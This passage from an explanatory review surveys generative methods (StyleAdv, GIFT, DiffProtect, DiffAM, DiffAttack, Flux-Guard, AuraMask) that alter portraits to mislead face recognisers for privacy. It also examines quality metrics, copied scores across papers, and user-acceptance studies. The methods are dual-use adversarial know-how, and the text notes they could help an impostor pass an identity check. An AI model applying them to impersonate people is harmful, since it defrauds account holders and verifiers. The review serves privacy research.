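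StyleAdv computes gradients on one face recogniser and sends only one to three pictures to a second, using the results to decide when to stop editing. This avoids unnecessary editing if the second recogniser is the one the user wants to evade. A user who doesn't know which recogniser she faces has to choose a stand-in. Le and Carlsson aim to fool only software and want people to still recognise the face.

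Li and colleagues argued that CLIP2Protect's search was too narrow. Makeup, they said, has only a small effect on the features recognisers use to tell people apart, so a change confined to makeup transfers poorly to other recognisers. Their method, GIFT, searches the code for all layers and needs no reference photograph or text. When they computed the change on one recogniser and tested it on three others, the whole-code search succeeded more often than the makeup-only search.

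GIFT spends most of its steps on recreating the photograph. It adjusts the code 1,200 times to reduce a mixture of mean squared error and LPIPS between the redrawn face and the original, and then only 50 times to mislead the recognisers. How well the first stage works depends on which of StyleGAN's internal descriptions serves as the code. Li and colleagues compared three:

- W, a single compact vector, is the easiest to edit but recreates photographs least faithfully. It gave the best transfer and an average FID of 42.1.
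- W⁺, which supplies a different vector to each layer, is the usual choice in this field. It gave an FID of 40.0 and weaker transfer than the other two.
- F, which uses features from inside the generator, recreates photographs best and is the hardest to edit. It gave an FID of 31.3 and transferred well, so GIFT uses it.

The FID for F stayed between 31.1 and 31.4 whichever recogniser was under attack, so much of the distance may come from the redrawing itself. The encoder was a weakness of StyleAdv too. Le and Carlsson wrote in their next paper, *DiffPrivate*, that StyleAdv's effectiveness depends partly on how well the encoder can recreate a face.

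A search of the whole code can also change who the person appears to be, because the early layers control the shape of the face. GIFT therefore adds a likeness term called key landmark regularisation. A separate network labels every pixel as skin, nose, hair and so on, and the term penalises differences between the label maps of the original and redrawn faces. Li and colleagues did not compare the pictures pixel by pixel because they expected this to cause artefacts and weaken the attack. They showed example pictures in which the person's appearance changes without the label term, but gave no figures for how much the term helps or how much it reduces the attack's success.

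### How diffusion models draw, and where the methods intervene

A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise. During training, its developers mix random noise n into a real picture x₀,

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · n,

and a network learns to predict n from xₜ. The number αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases. At αₜ = 0.64, for example, the picture keeps 80% of its strength and the noise has 60% of its full strength. To generate a face, the software starts from pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the software works out the clean picture that this prediction implies and moves to a slightly lower noise level.

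A variant called DDIM removes the randomness from these steps, so the software can also run them in reverse, turning a photograph into a noise map from which the original steps approximately reconstruct it. This inversion serves as the encoder. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion run these steps on a compressed representation of the image and convert the result into pixels at the end.

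*DiffProtect* (Liu, Lau and Chellappa, 2023) uses a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes a portrait as a semantic code z, holding high-level features of the face, and a noise map, holding the remaining detail. It keeps the noise map fixed and adjusts z in 50 small steps, following the sign of the gradient as I-FGSM does. Each number in z can change by at most γ = 0.03. This limit resembles a pixel budget, but it applies to z instead of the pixels, so the changes appear as a slightly different expression or face shape.

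The bound alone did not always keep the face the same. In one example, a man's square face became heart-shaped like the target's. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added a penalty on changes to the label map of the face, which GIFT later borrowed. As they raised its weight λ from 0 to 0.5, the face became square again. Success against MobileFace fell by about a quarter, from 60.5% to 46.1%, while FID improved by 7%, from 33.4 to 31.2, though FID is a poor measure of whether a face has kept its shape. Liu and colleagues set λ to zero by default.

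Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at each of 50 pairs of original and altered pictures. They rated how likely it was that both pictures showed the same person, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Bound γ on the semantic code | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8.9 |
| 0.01 | 8.7 |
| 0.02 | 7.9 |
| 0.03 | 7.0 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 |

The average rating at a bound of 0.05 is exactly the midpoint of the scale. Liu and colleagues recommended a bound no higher than 0.03. The study did not report a rating for two genuine photographs of the same person, which would have shown how far a rating of 7.0 is from normal.

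To test whether diffusion models are better for this purpose than GANs, Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of search on a GAN-based autoencoder. It succeeded against IRSE50 for 33.0% of CelebA-HQ portraits, compared with 60.7% for the diffusion model, and the pictures looked worse. But the bound was 0.1 for the GAN's code and 0.02 for the diffusion model's, and because the two codes have different scales, these bounds don't show whether both searches had the same freedom. GIFT, which searches a GAN's code without any bound, later reached 95.7% on the same recogniser, while DiffProtect's best figure was 78.4%. GIFT and DiffProtect also differed in other ways, but freedom to search seems to matter at least as much as the type of generator.

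Adv-Diffusion, published in 2024 by Decheng Liu and colleagues, adds the adversarial change to the latent code of a diffusion model. According to the *DiffAttack* paper, which presents a rival method, Adv-Diffusion is slow because it takes many optimisation steps, and its images can have distorted hair, backgrounds and facial proportions.

### Makeup without words

DiffAM returns to makeup transfer and replaces CLIP2Protect's text with a reference photograph of someone wearing makeup. It first removes the makeup from the photograph by retraining a diffusion model until its output has moved, in CLIP's embedding space, in the direction from "face with makeup" to "face without makeup". Words are precise enough for this step because removing any kind of makeup leads to the same bare face.

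This produces two pictures of the same person in the same pose, y with makeup and ŷ without. Subtracting their CLIP embeddings mostly cancels the person and leaves the makeup:

d = CLIP(y) − CLIP(ŷ).

A second diffusion model then redraws the user's photograph x as x′, and is trained to make CLIP(x′) − CLIP(x) point the same way as d. Another loss term matches the colours in three regions of the face to the reference, which sets the strength of the makeup. As usual, the surrogate models are used to move the embedding of x′ towards the target. The likeness term combines LPIPS with the average pixel difference between x′ and x.

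Sun and colleagues got a larger improvement more simply, by limiting the noise they added. A diffusion model determines the layout and shape of a face in the early, noisy steps and the fine detail in the late ones. Makeup is fine detail, so DiffAM adds only enough noise to reach step 60 of the diffusion process, which leaves the rest of the face largely intact. When Sun and colleagues started from noisier versions, facial features changed.

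| DiffAM setting | FID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Noise up to step 200 | 47.3 | 18.7 dB |
| Noise up to step 100 | 32.5 | 19.9 dB |
| Noise up to step 60 | 26.1 | 20.5 dB |
| Step 60, without the makeup direction d | 33.7 | 19.3 dB |

Removing the direction d left visible flaws in the makeup, because the remaining colour term treats each region of the face separately. Sun and colleagues did not report success rates for these settings, so the table doesn't show whether a less noisy start weakened the attack. Unlike the shared scheme, DiffAM leaves the code of each photograph unchanged and retrains the generator, using 200 portraits and one target, so a new target requires new training.

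DiffPrivate alters a portrait in one of two modes. The edit mode uses the same kind of diffusion autoencoder as DiffProtect to adjust facial attributes until the identity shifts. The perturb mode makes subtler changes with Stable Diffusion. It optimises the text embedding that accompanies the photograph, uses the model's attention maps to locate the areas that matter for identity, and spreads the change over several denoising steps. Le and Carlsson say the effect often resembles a beauty filter. They let users choose the strength and left studies of what users want to future work.

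### Denoising removes the inserted change

In all methods that alter a noisy code, the network that removes the noise can also remove the adversarial change. It was trained on ordinary pictures with random noise added, so it tends to subtract whatever does not fit an ordinary face. Each further step brings the face closer to those ordinary pictures. A recognition company can use the same effect as a defence by cleaning pictures with a diffusion model before comparing them.

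The strength of the effect depends on how many denoising steps follow the change. Making the change earlier lets the search alter more of the face, because the model has not yet determined most of it, but also leaves more denoising steps that can weaken the change.

Salar and colleagues tried to make the network keep the change. Stable Diffusion also takes a text embedding as input at every step, even when there is no text. This "null-text" embedding is normally a fixed list of numbers, but their method adjusts it for each photograph and step, in two stages.

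1. The software runs 20 steps of inversion on the photograph and records the codes along the way. Starting from the third, it denoises again and tunes the null-text embedding at each step until the code it gets, z̄ₜ₋₁, matches the recorded zₜ₋₁. The quantity to minimise is ‖zₜ₋₁ − z̄ₜ₋₁‖².
2. It freezes the tuned embeddings and changes the code at the third step 35 times, so that the finished face moves towards the target in the surrogates' embeddings.

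The first stage, before any attack, teaches the model to reproduce this particular photograph, including texture it would otherwise smooth away. Salar and colleagues argue that a model tuned to preserve fine detail also preserves more of the adversarial change.

Their ablation supports this, though the benefit depends on where the search starts. Success fell when the search began at the fifth or seventh step, where more denoising follows, and the tuned embeddings helped most there. FID stayed fairly level with them and rose without them. The benefit looks smaller at the start of the process. For four example portraits, Face++'s average confidence that the image showed the target was 40.9 for the originals, 75.9 for portraits altered without the tuned embeddings, and 79.3 for those altered with them. Most of the increase therefore occurred without the tuning, at least on these four portraits,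 which the researchers selected.

They also tested a more direct remedy, changing the code at all three remaining steps instead of only the first. The later changes then pass through fewer denoising steps. With MobileFace as the unseen recogniser, the success rate rose slightly, from 91.6% to 93.4%, but FID worsened from 12.7 to 15.7 and the time per picture rose from 15 to 23 seconds. Tuning the embeddings gave almost the same success rate and better pictures.

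To keep the face looking like the original, the method uses Stable Diffusion's self-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the picture draws on every other part while the model redraws it. The maps capture the geometry of a face without its exact colours. The software computes them once with the original code and penalises departures from them during the search. Without this penalty, Salar and colleagues measured higher success but a clearly worse FID, and the face could come to resemble the target more than the original. They chose the penalty over a bound on the code, which they said would have weakened the attack.

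They also blame the cleaning effect for DiffProtect's lower success rate, but they tested this explanation only on their own method. DiffProtect differs from that method by feeding its altered code z into the network at every denoising step instead of only at the start. It also limits the change to 0.03, which could by itself explain a weaker attack. Liu and colleagues found that DiffProtect's changes survived a diffusion-based defence better than noise did, which they attributed to changes in facial features being hard to remove as noise.

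### An adapter for each pair of faces

Another option is to change the network that does the cleaning. *DiffAttack* (July 2026) trains an adapter for each pair of source and target faces, using a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The large tables of weights in Stable Diffusion stay frozen. For each chosen table, the software trains two narrow ones and adds their product to the original. A table of 1,280 by 1,280 weights holds about 1.6 million numbers, while two narrow tables of width 16 need only 40,960.

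The software adds a fixed amount of noise to the code of the photograph, removes it in a single step with the adapted network, and decodes the face. The surrogates score the result, and the gradient updates the adapter. After 45 rounds, the adapter is ready for this one pair of faces. As in DiffAM, too little noise limits the change, and too much destroys the structure of the original.

Three terms guide the training:

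- A target term rewards similarity to the target, up to each surrogate's threshold.
- A direction term asks that the embedding move straight from the source towards the target.
- A suppression term penalises any similarity to the source that remains above a small margin.

With the target term alone, some faces ended up partway between the source and target identities, especially in difficult poses. The direction term made the movement more consistent, and the suppression term reduced the remaining similarity to the source. DiffAttack reports these observations without numbers.

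None of the three terms compares the new picture with the photograph. The paper's problem statement limits the difference between them, but the loss that the software minimises does not. The likeness has to come from the starting code, the fixed amount of noise and the short training. DiffAttack reports a PSNR of 24.5 dB, a root-mean-square change of about 15 steps. Parlayıcı and colleagues' noise, with a budget of 16 steps, changed pictures by about 12.5 steps. The two tests used different portraits and processing, but they suggest that these generated faces differ from their originals, pixel by pixel, at least as much as strongly noisy ones do.

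### Protecting an edited portrait

*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a newer case, in which someone has an AI tool edit her portrait before she posts it. Such tools are usually designed to preserve the face, so a recogniser can still match the result. Flux-Guard combines the edit with protection against recognition. It uses FLUX.1, an open generator that learns a nearly straight path from noise to picture, so it needs few steps.

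The edit takes 25 denoising steps. In the first five, the model reuses internal values from the inversion of the original photograph to preserve the layout of the face. In the next fifteen, a text prompt such as "glasses and lipstick" guides the area to be edited, while the rest of the image follows the inversion in reverse to reproduce the original. The search for a misleading embedding takes place only in the last five steps, which fill in fine detail, with ten updates of the latent code at each. Few denoising steps then remain that could remove the change.

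The likeness term compares features from VGG, an older image network, between the protected picture and the same edit without protection. It therefore doesn't count any change in appearance that the edit itself has caused. The weight of the attack depends on the measured difference p:

ω = 0.05 + 0.95 / (1 + exp(20 (p − 0.3))).

The attack has a weight of 0.89 when p is 0.2, 0.53 when p is 0.3 and 0.16 when p is 0.4. The search therefore attacks most strongly on faces that have room for more change, and more weakly on those that already look different.

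Adding this adaptive weight raised success from 75.5% to 85.4% on IR152 and from 46.5% to 62.9% on FaceNet. Wang and colleagues did not give quality scores for that comparison, so part of the gain may have come from allowing more visible change. In a separate test, giving the likeness term more weight improved the pictures but lowered success.

### Seconds per picture

Computing noise requires only the gradients of a few recognisers at each step. Latent search also has to run the generator and backpropagate through it. If DiffProtect used 100 denoising steps for each of its 50 updates, it would need 5,000 passes through the network. Liu and colleagues cut this to 5 steps per update, or 250 passes, and kept the full 100 steps for the finished picture. A portrait took about 36 seconds on a server with eight Nvidia A5000 graphics cards. A faster version, which estimates the face from a single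 step per update, took 19 seconds but lowered success on IRSE50 from 78.4% to 68.4%.

Salar and colleagues timed several methods on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a top-end graphics card. Their own took about 15 seconds per picture, DiffProtect 19 and CLIP2Protect 30. AMT-GAN and DiffAM took less than a second because they do the search during training, but they have to be retrained for each new target. A company that offers one or a few fixed targets could do that training once, but someone who wants her own target would find a slower method more practical.

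None of these times is long for a single profile picture, though few people own such a card. An online service could do the computing, but the user would have to send it her unprotected photograph, as with LowKey.

### Faces that drift towards the target

A generator can turn a square jaw into a heart-shaped one, which a pixel budget of 16 steps does not allow. Recognisers are trained to measure how alike two faces are, so one easy way to raise the score is to make the face actually look more like the target. Liu and colleagues and Salar and colleagues both observed this. Some of the success of latent search may therefore come from real resemblance, and accepting such a picture is only partly an error. Raters in the DiffProtect study judged whether they still saw the original person, but not whether they also saw the target.

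The likeness terms prevent drift only indirectly. A face recogniser is the obvious tool for checking whether two pictures show the same person, but the attack is trying to mislead recognisers. For the protected face, researchers therefore have to rely on substitutes such as label maps, attention maps and general image features. Sun and colleagues did use a recogniser-based identity term when removing makeup from the reference photograph, where no one's identity needs to be hidden. A label map records the position and width of the nose, but not changes to its bridge or to the skin, which can matter a great deal to the person in the picture.

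A slight change to the face affects users more than noise does in one respect. A friend who sees noise on a portrait still sees the same face, but if the face itself has changed slightly, the friend may notice nothing wrong with the photograph and simply think it is a poor likeness. However, a user can look at the result before posting it and choose a weaker setting, and both Liu and colleagues and Le and Carlsson leave that choice to her.

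### Impersonation as a form of privacy

Most of these methods hide a person by making software mistake her for someone else. Salar and colleagues point out that this can misrepresent a real person who has not agreed to it, a concern Yang and colleagues also raised with TIP-IM.

Pure dodging avoids imitating a real person, but Salar and colleagues found that it distorted the pictures more. They attribute this to dodging having no set direction, whereas a target gives the search a particular face to aim for. They therefore moved the embedding both away from the person and towards a synthetic face from an image generator. In tests on 500 people with two photographs each, success rates ranged from 85.0% to 90.2% across four recognisers, compared with 62.8% to 93.5% for CLIP2Protect, which uses a real person as the target. The examples also looked more natural than those from dodging alone. A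 synthetic face could still resemble a real person by chance, but no one had chosen that person as the target.

An impostor can use the same search by supplying an account holder's photograph as the target. Drift toward the account holder's appearance would then help the impostor, because a clerk comparing the two pictures would see more resemblance. DiffAttack's developers describe their work as security analysis and privacy protection, and do not release adapters trained for particular people. The code for StyleAdv, Flux-Guard and the method of Salar and colleagues is public.

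The published success rates are a poor guide to how an impostor would fare at a real identity check, because most were measured at a false-accept rate of 1%, far higher than such a check is likely to allow. Salar et al. and Sun et al. did at least use different photographs of the target for the search and the test, as an impostor would usually have to.

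## Quality scores and users' judgements, 2024–2026

Researchers who replaced noise with generators claimed that the new pictures fool more recognisers and look better. *DiffAttack* gives figures for both claims, comparing its own method with TIP-IM's noise and with four methods that redraw the portrait using a diffusion model. The previous section described two of these, Adv-Diffusion and DiffAM. The third, from *Adv-CPG* (2025), draws a new portrait in a setting the user describes in words, such as a park, and works the target's identity into the face. The fourth, DiffAIM, from *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025), steers the face towards the target during the last 20 of 100 denoising steps.

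The success rates are averages for impersonation on four unseen recognisers and two collections of portraits, at a false-accept rate of 1%.

| Method | Success | FID (lower is better) | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM (noise) | 50.0% | 38.73 | 33.21 dB | 0.924 |
| Adv-Diffusion | 57.1% | 22.58 | 28.85 dB | 0.805 |
| DiffAM | 74.5% | 26.10 | 20.53 dB | 0.886 |
| Adv-CPG | 79.7% | 26.07 | 29.99 dB | 0.897 |
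| DiffAIM | 82.9% | 23.23 | 25.39 dB | 0.739 |
| DiffAttack | 84.9% | 27.58 | 24.54 dB | 0.961 |

All five generators have higher attack success than the noise method, TIP-IM. Adv-Diffusion has the best FID, TIP-IM the best PSNR and DiffAttack the best SSIM. TIP-IM has by far the worst FID, but its SSIM is second only to DiffAttack's, so the claim that generated faces look better than noise depends almost entirely on FID. *DiffAttack* emphasises its high SSIM and calls its FID competitive, although the other four generators all have better FIDs.

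### Why the scores disagree

PSNR depends only on the size of the change. TIP-IM's 33.21 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 5.6 steps out of 255, and DiffAM's 20.53 dB to 24 steps. Much of DiffAM's change, like AMT-GAN's, is makeup the user asked for, but it lowers PSNR as much as a blemish of the same size would.

SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark. Makeup recolours whole regions but leaves most edges where they were, which is probably why DiffAM has an SSIM of 0.886 despite its low PSNR. Adv-Diffusion changes the pixels less but has a lower SSIM, probably because its decoder redraws every hair and pore with small errors.

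FID responds to flaws that many pictures share. If all the portraits carry a similar grain, their Inception features shift in a similar direction, which moves the set's average. A generator trained on portraits tends to produce pictures whose statistics resemble those of ordinary portraits. Hu and colleagues relied on this when they compared AMT-GAN's makeup with TIP-IM's noise. The makeup had lower PSNR and SSIM but better FID, and they concluded that arranging a change well matters more than keeping it small.

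That is a reasonable reading, but FID does not measure whether people still look like themselves, because it never pairs a portrait with its original. If 1,000 unaltered portraits were shuffled among their owners, FID would still be zero, the best possible score. It also need not rise when faces drift towards their targets, as some did in the previous section.

PSNR and SSIM compare each picture with its own original, but they average over the whole image. If noise left a faint moustache on a woman's lip by darkening only 1% of the pixel values by 40 steps, the PSNR would be 36 dB, better than any method in the table, but anyone looking at the portrait would see the moustache.

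### The same figures in paper after paper

Scores can be compared fairly only if they were calculated in the same way on the same pictures. Many figures in these tables are copied from earlier papers. Hu and colleagues reported in 2022 that TIP-IM had an FID of 38.7357, a PSNR of 33.2089 and an SSIM of 0.9214. Salar and colleagues printed the same three numbers in 2025. *Adv-CPG* gives slightly different ones, 38.7325, 33.2106 and 0.9236, and the figures in *DiffAttack* match these after rounding.

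*DiffAttack* reports quality scores for five rival methods, and the scores for four of them match those in *Adv-CPG* after rounding or dropping the last digits. DiffAM's scores go back further, to Sun and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024. The table therefore seems to compare DiffAttack's new pictures with scores that other groups measured on different portraits, with different targets.

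Copying scores from earlier papers saves work and does little harm when everyone runs exactly the same test. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* reports quality scores for older methods that differ widely from those in earlier papers, which suggests how much scores can change when the tests differ. In this table, the earlier figures for TIP-IM and AMT-GAN come from Hu and colleagues, and those for CLIP2Protect and DiffAM come from Sun and colleagues.

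| Method | Earlier FID | FID in the DiffAIM comparison | Earlier PSNR | PSNR in the DiffAIM comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 38.7 | 97.0 | 33.2 dB | 26.3 dB |
| AMT-GAN | 34.4 | 43.8 | 19.5 dB | 19.8 dB |
| CLIP2Protect | 37.1 | 54.0 | 19.4 dB | 19.5 dB |
| DiffAM | 26.1 | 71.5 | 20.5 dB | 15.3 dB |

In its own paper, DiffAM beat AMT-GAN and CLIP2Protect on every score. In the DiffAIM comparison, it has the lowest PSNR and SSIM of all the methods, and only TIP-IM has a worse FID. DiffAIM also scored worse outside its own paper, which reported an FID of 15.6 and an SSIM of 0.811. *DiffAttack* reports 23.2 and 0.739 for it, the lowest SSIM in that table.

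Such differences can have innocent causes. FID depends on how many pictures researchers use, at what size, and which real photographs they choose for comparison, and makeup scores depend on the reference photograph. The settings of an attack matter too. TIP-IM's makers limited the change in any pixel value to 12 steps, but a PSNR of 26.3 dB means a root-mean-square change of 12.4 steps, so the noise in the DiffAIM comparison was probably stronger. In both sets of measurements, TIP-IM has the worst FID and a much higher PSNR than the makeup methods, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

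The DiffAIM comparison also pairs new quality scores for TIP-IM with success rates identical to those Hu and colleagues reported in 2022. The scores and rates probably describe different pictures, since the quality scores come from much stronger noise. Noise that strong would normally fool more recognisers than the old rates indicate, so the comparison may understate how well TIP-IM works at the noise level that makes its pictures look bad.

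*DiffAttack* lists 56 success rates for seven earlier methods, and 53 of them equal the corresponding rate in *Adv-CPG* multiplied by 0.97, to the second decimal. The other three differ from that product by between 0.01 and 1 percentage point. A pattern this regular is hard to explain if the researchers ran the seven methods again. *DiffAttack* doesn't explain the factor, and the numbers may have come from another paper that drew on *Adv-CPG*. The reduction is too small to change the ranking. Without it, DiffAM would average 76.8% instead of 74.5%.

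### Few viewers have compared the two kinds of picture

Few studies have shown people both kinds of picture, which would be the most direct test. In the closest comparison, the SemanticAdv study, participants picked blended portraits as reasonable-looking somewhat more often than portraits with noise. But that study used an older generator, and its white-box noise is weaker than the noise needed to fool unseen recognisers. Raters in the DiffProtect study judged only DiffProtect's own pictures.

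*DiffAttack*, *Adv-CPG*, the DiffAIM paper and the work of Sun and colleagues compare pictures using formulas and the researchers' own descriptions of examples. *DiffAttack* reports ghosting and unnatural skin in TIP-IM's pictures and heavy purple tones in DiffAM's, and describes its own as indistinguishable from genuine photographs. Some of these descriptions are probably right, but the researchers knew which pictures were theirs and had chosen which ones to show.

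The better evidence about users concerns noise and ordinary photo filters. It shows what people object to but doesn't settle whether a face redrawn by a diffusion model looks better than a noisy one.

### Fifteen people and their own photographs

For *The Subversive AI Acceptance Scale (SAIA-8)* (2024), Logas, Garg and colleagues interviewed 15 people in the United States for about an hour each. Participants brought five photographs each that they had thought of sharing but had kept back over privacy concerns. They picked one and tried four methods on it: Fawkes, LowKey, pixelating the face and covering the face with an emoji. They described their reactions, said whether they would post the result, and ranked the methods. The researchers never saw the photographs.

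Two researchers sorted the comments into four themes.

- **Aesthetics.** Participants disliked changes of colour and texture that didn't fit the rest of the picture. One noticed that the skin on his face no longer matched the skin on his body, and another had turned "beet red for some reason".
- **Identity modification.** The filters made people look older, ill or less human. One participant said LowKey "makes me look diseased", and others compared themselves to zombies. LowKey gave one person a moustache in a photograph for which they had spent about 40 minutes on makeup to avoid looking masculine.
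- **Shareability.** Some felt that an altered face defeated the purpose of posting the picture, or that friends and family would ask about it.
- **Scepticism of protection.** Participants could still recognise themselves, so they doubted that software would fail to.

Only one of the 15 liked the noise filters. She was a transgender woman who had not had facial surgery, and both Fawkes and LowKey had softened her brow and changed her jawline in ways she welcomed. She wanted to use them again, though she worried about having to explain the pictures to her family.

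The last theme creates a dilemma for designers of noise. Most participants disliked the change when they could see it. When they couldn't, as with Fawkes on its low setting, they doubted that it did anything. Many preferred pixelation or the emoji because they could see how these hid the face. One participant thought an emoji still achieved 80% of what a casual portrait is for. Logas and colleagues concluded that filters should make visible changes that people like, rather than aim to be imperceptible.

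The evidence for the dilemma is thin because it comes from only 15 people, 13 of them under 35. The researchers also first asked them about their privacy habits and had them bring photographs they already considered sensitive. Someone choosing a holiday picture might worry less about whether a filter works. The distrust may also fade with better information, such as seeing a recogniser fail on one's own picture, which none of the participants did. The dislike of visible noise is better supported, because people in the Face-Off study were also reluctant to post noisy portraits.

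### Eight statements

Logas and colleagues then turned the interviews into a questionnaire that other researchers could use instead of PSNR or LPIPS. They wrote 106 statements based on the four themes and shortened the list in steps.

1. They asked 47 people with experience of surveys to comment on the wording. The researchers rewrote or dropped unclear statements, added some opposites, and kept 53.
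2. Sixty people rated filtered pictures with these statements. Eight statements went because nearly everyone answered them alike.
3. Fifty more people answered the remaining 45. The researchers cut these to 21, removing statements that largely duplicated others.
4. Answers from another 75 people led to the final eight.

In the last step, the researchers used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to different statements rise and fall together. It is usually between 0 and 1, and 0.7 is a common minimum. Alpha rose from 0.44 to 0.87 as they removed statements, including every one about whether the filter protects privacy. The scale therefore measures whether people accept the look of a picture, but not whether they trust the protection.

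Respondents rate their agreement with each of the eight statements from 1 to 5. Four say that the changes make the respondent uncomfortable, are immediately noticeable, affect their looks in a worrying way, or would prompt questions from family and friends. One says that the filter makes them look less human. The last three say that it defeats the purpose of sharing, that the respondent wouldn't post the picture, and that they would rarely use the filter. Because all eight are complaints, people who tend to agree with any statement would give a filter a worse score, which may partly explain the high alpha.

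In a final check, 30 people applied Fawkes or LowKey at a high setting to their own photographs. Their average answers ranged from 3.5 to 4.3, all on the side of rejection. They agreed most strongly that family or friends would ask about the picture. The scores correlated at 0.61 with a questionnaire on the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at faces that are almost human, but at only 0.12 with general concern about privacy. In the Face-Off study, privacy-conscious participants had been somewhat more willing to post noisy portraits. Thirty people are too few to rule out such an effect, but it doesn't seem to be strong.

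### Filters that change more and please more

Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026), whose team includes three of the scale's makers, tried to hide the protection in the kind of photo filter people already use. In *AuraMask*, they trained networks to imitate 40 Instagram filters while misleading a face recogniser.

Each network takes a portrait x and returns a filtered version x̂. During training, ordinary software applies the real filter to the same portrait, and one part of the loss measures how far x̂ is from that result. The other part is

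|cos(f(x), f(x̂))| − τ,

where f computes the embedding and τ is the recogniser's threshold. Earlier tools pushed the similarity as far down as it would go, towards −1. With the absolute value, the lowest loss is at a similarity of 0, where the embeddings are at right angles. That is normally enough to break a match, and going further would only alter the picture more. Subtracting τ shifts the number without moving this optimum. Once trained, a network filters a picture in one to three seconds, while Fawkes and LowKey can take minutes.

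The researchers trained two versions of each filter, a single-target version against the recogniser ArcFace alone and an ensemble version against both ArcFace and VGGFace2. Neither version used FaceNet in training. The table gives the share of filtered portraits that each recogniser still matched to their unfiltered originals for one filter, the black-and-white Moon.

| Filter | ArcFace | VGGFace2 | FaceNet |
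|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| Fawkes, high setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| Moon, single-target | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| Moon, ensemble | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

LowKey does so badly here because each picture is compared with its own original, the hardest case for a protective filter. In a test with two different photographs of each person, it cut ArcFace's share of correct matches from 90.5% to 12.2%.

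The user study had 630 participants in two rounds of 315. Each saw an original portrait beside one other version and rated it on the eight-statement scale. That version was an unchanged copy, the original altered by Fawkes or LowKey, or the original with one of four AuraMask filters. Moon makes the photo black and white, Nashville and Dogpatch change the warmth of the colours, and Sutro darkens the edges. In the first round, the software picked portraits at random from 1,000 photographs, some of which were blurred, dark or not of people. In the second, the researchers used five clear, well-lit faces.

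LowKey's pictures stayed closest to the originals by the formulas but were among the least accepted. Moon changed the pictures most and was the most accepted of the six filters, even though it removes all colour and one of the eight statements counts against a filter if the change is immediately noticeable.

The next table shows how many more points each AuraMask filter scored than the two noise tools. Adding up the eight answers, as the scale's makers did, gives a total between 8 and 40.

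| Filter | Above Fawkes, round 1 | Above Fawkes, round 2 | Above LowKey, round 1 | Above LowKey, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 5.7 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Nashville | 4.4 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Sutro | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Dogpatch | 1.7 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The last column corrects an apparent error in the published table, where the figures seem to be misaligned with the filter names. The difference between a filter's lead over Fawkes and its lead over LowKey should be the same for every filter, and it is once the figures are moved by one row. The same arithmetic gives 3.6 for Dogpatch.

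Only Moon scored significantly higher than LowKey in both rounds. In the second, the other three also scored higher than LowKey, but not significantly. The leads over Fawkes were all significant except Dogpatch's in the first round. The second round is closer to what users would post, but it used only five faces.

Participants also chose up to three filters they would use on their own photographs, from 12 AuraMask filters and two noise tools, Fawkes and LowKey. Moon, Amaro and Sutro were the most popular. Most AuraMask filters did significantly better than the noise tools, but 1977 and Sierra did worse than both. People evidently judge the particular look, and may dislike a filter even if it has an Instagram style.

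The largest caveat is that participants saw only the single-target versions. VGGFace2 still matched 99.6% of portraits filtered with single-target Moon, and FaceNet matched 87.4%, as the table of matches shows. The ensemble versions protect far better against recognisers they were not trained on, but they alter the nose or leave ghostly shapes around the head. Lagogiannis and colleagues left them out of the study because they assumed that people would dislike these flaws. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people accept a filter that also works against recognisers it was not trained on.

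The study also cannot separate the effect of the filter from that of the protection. No participant saw an ordinary Moon filter without the adversarial change, so the effect of that change on the ratings is unknown. No one saw LowKey's noise in black and white either, which would have hidden some of the discoloured skin that people complained about in the interviews. Participants also rated strangers' faces, which probably made them more tolerant than they would have been of their own.

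Always using the same filter has a further drawback, because ArcFace matched two photographs of a person with the same filter about as often as two unfiltered ones. A user who posts only in black and white would therefore leave her pictures easy to link to each other. Lagogiannis and colleagues suggest varying the filter, but photographs with certain pairs of different filters also matched often.

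### Does the noise cost everyone the same?

An average score can hide differences between groups of people. Merino and King (2024), in *Who Wore It Best?*, ran Fawkes on about 127,000 American mugshots of Black and white men and women. They used ArcFace and a commercial recogniser to score the similarity between photographs of the same person, and measured protection by how far the noise lowered those scores. Their measure, d-prime, is the difference between the average scores with and without noise, divided by the scores' typical spread.

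They measured visible disturbance with three formulas that compare a picture with its original. VIF mainly measures fine detail, PieAPP predicts which of two pictures people would prefer, and DISTS compares structure and texture. The table gives the results at Fawkes's high setting. Higher numbers mean more protection in the first two columns and more visible disturbance in the others.

| Group | Protection, ArcFace | Protection, commercial | VIF | PieAPP | DISTS |
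|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 2.82 | 0.67 | 0.205 | 0.297 | 0.039 |
| Black men | 3.13 | 0.83 | 0.237 | 0.336 | 0.055 |
| White women | 2.10 | 0.60 | 0.182 | 0.331 | 0.030 |
| White men | 2.78 | 0.59 | 0.227 | 0.344 | 0.042 |

Black men got the most protection against both recognisers. Their pictures were also the most disturbed as measured by VIF and DISTS, and white women's were the least. PieAPP scores, however, show the largest change in white men's pictures and the smallest in Black women's. These measures rank groups of people differently, much as FID and PSNR rank methods differently.

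Merino and King divided protection by disturbance to compare how much protection each group got relative to the damage to its photographs, and concluded that Black people as a group did better than white people. The result depends on how disturbance is measured. With ArcFace at the high setting, Black men rank second of the four groups if the divisor is VIF and last if it is DISTS. The researchers found no meaningful difference in disturbance among the four groups, only between the two races. The photographs were also mugshots, which have a plain grey background and even lighting, and nobody judged them by eye.

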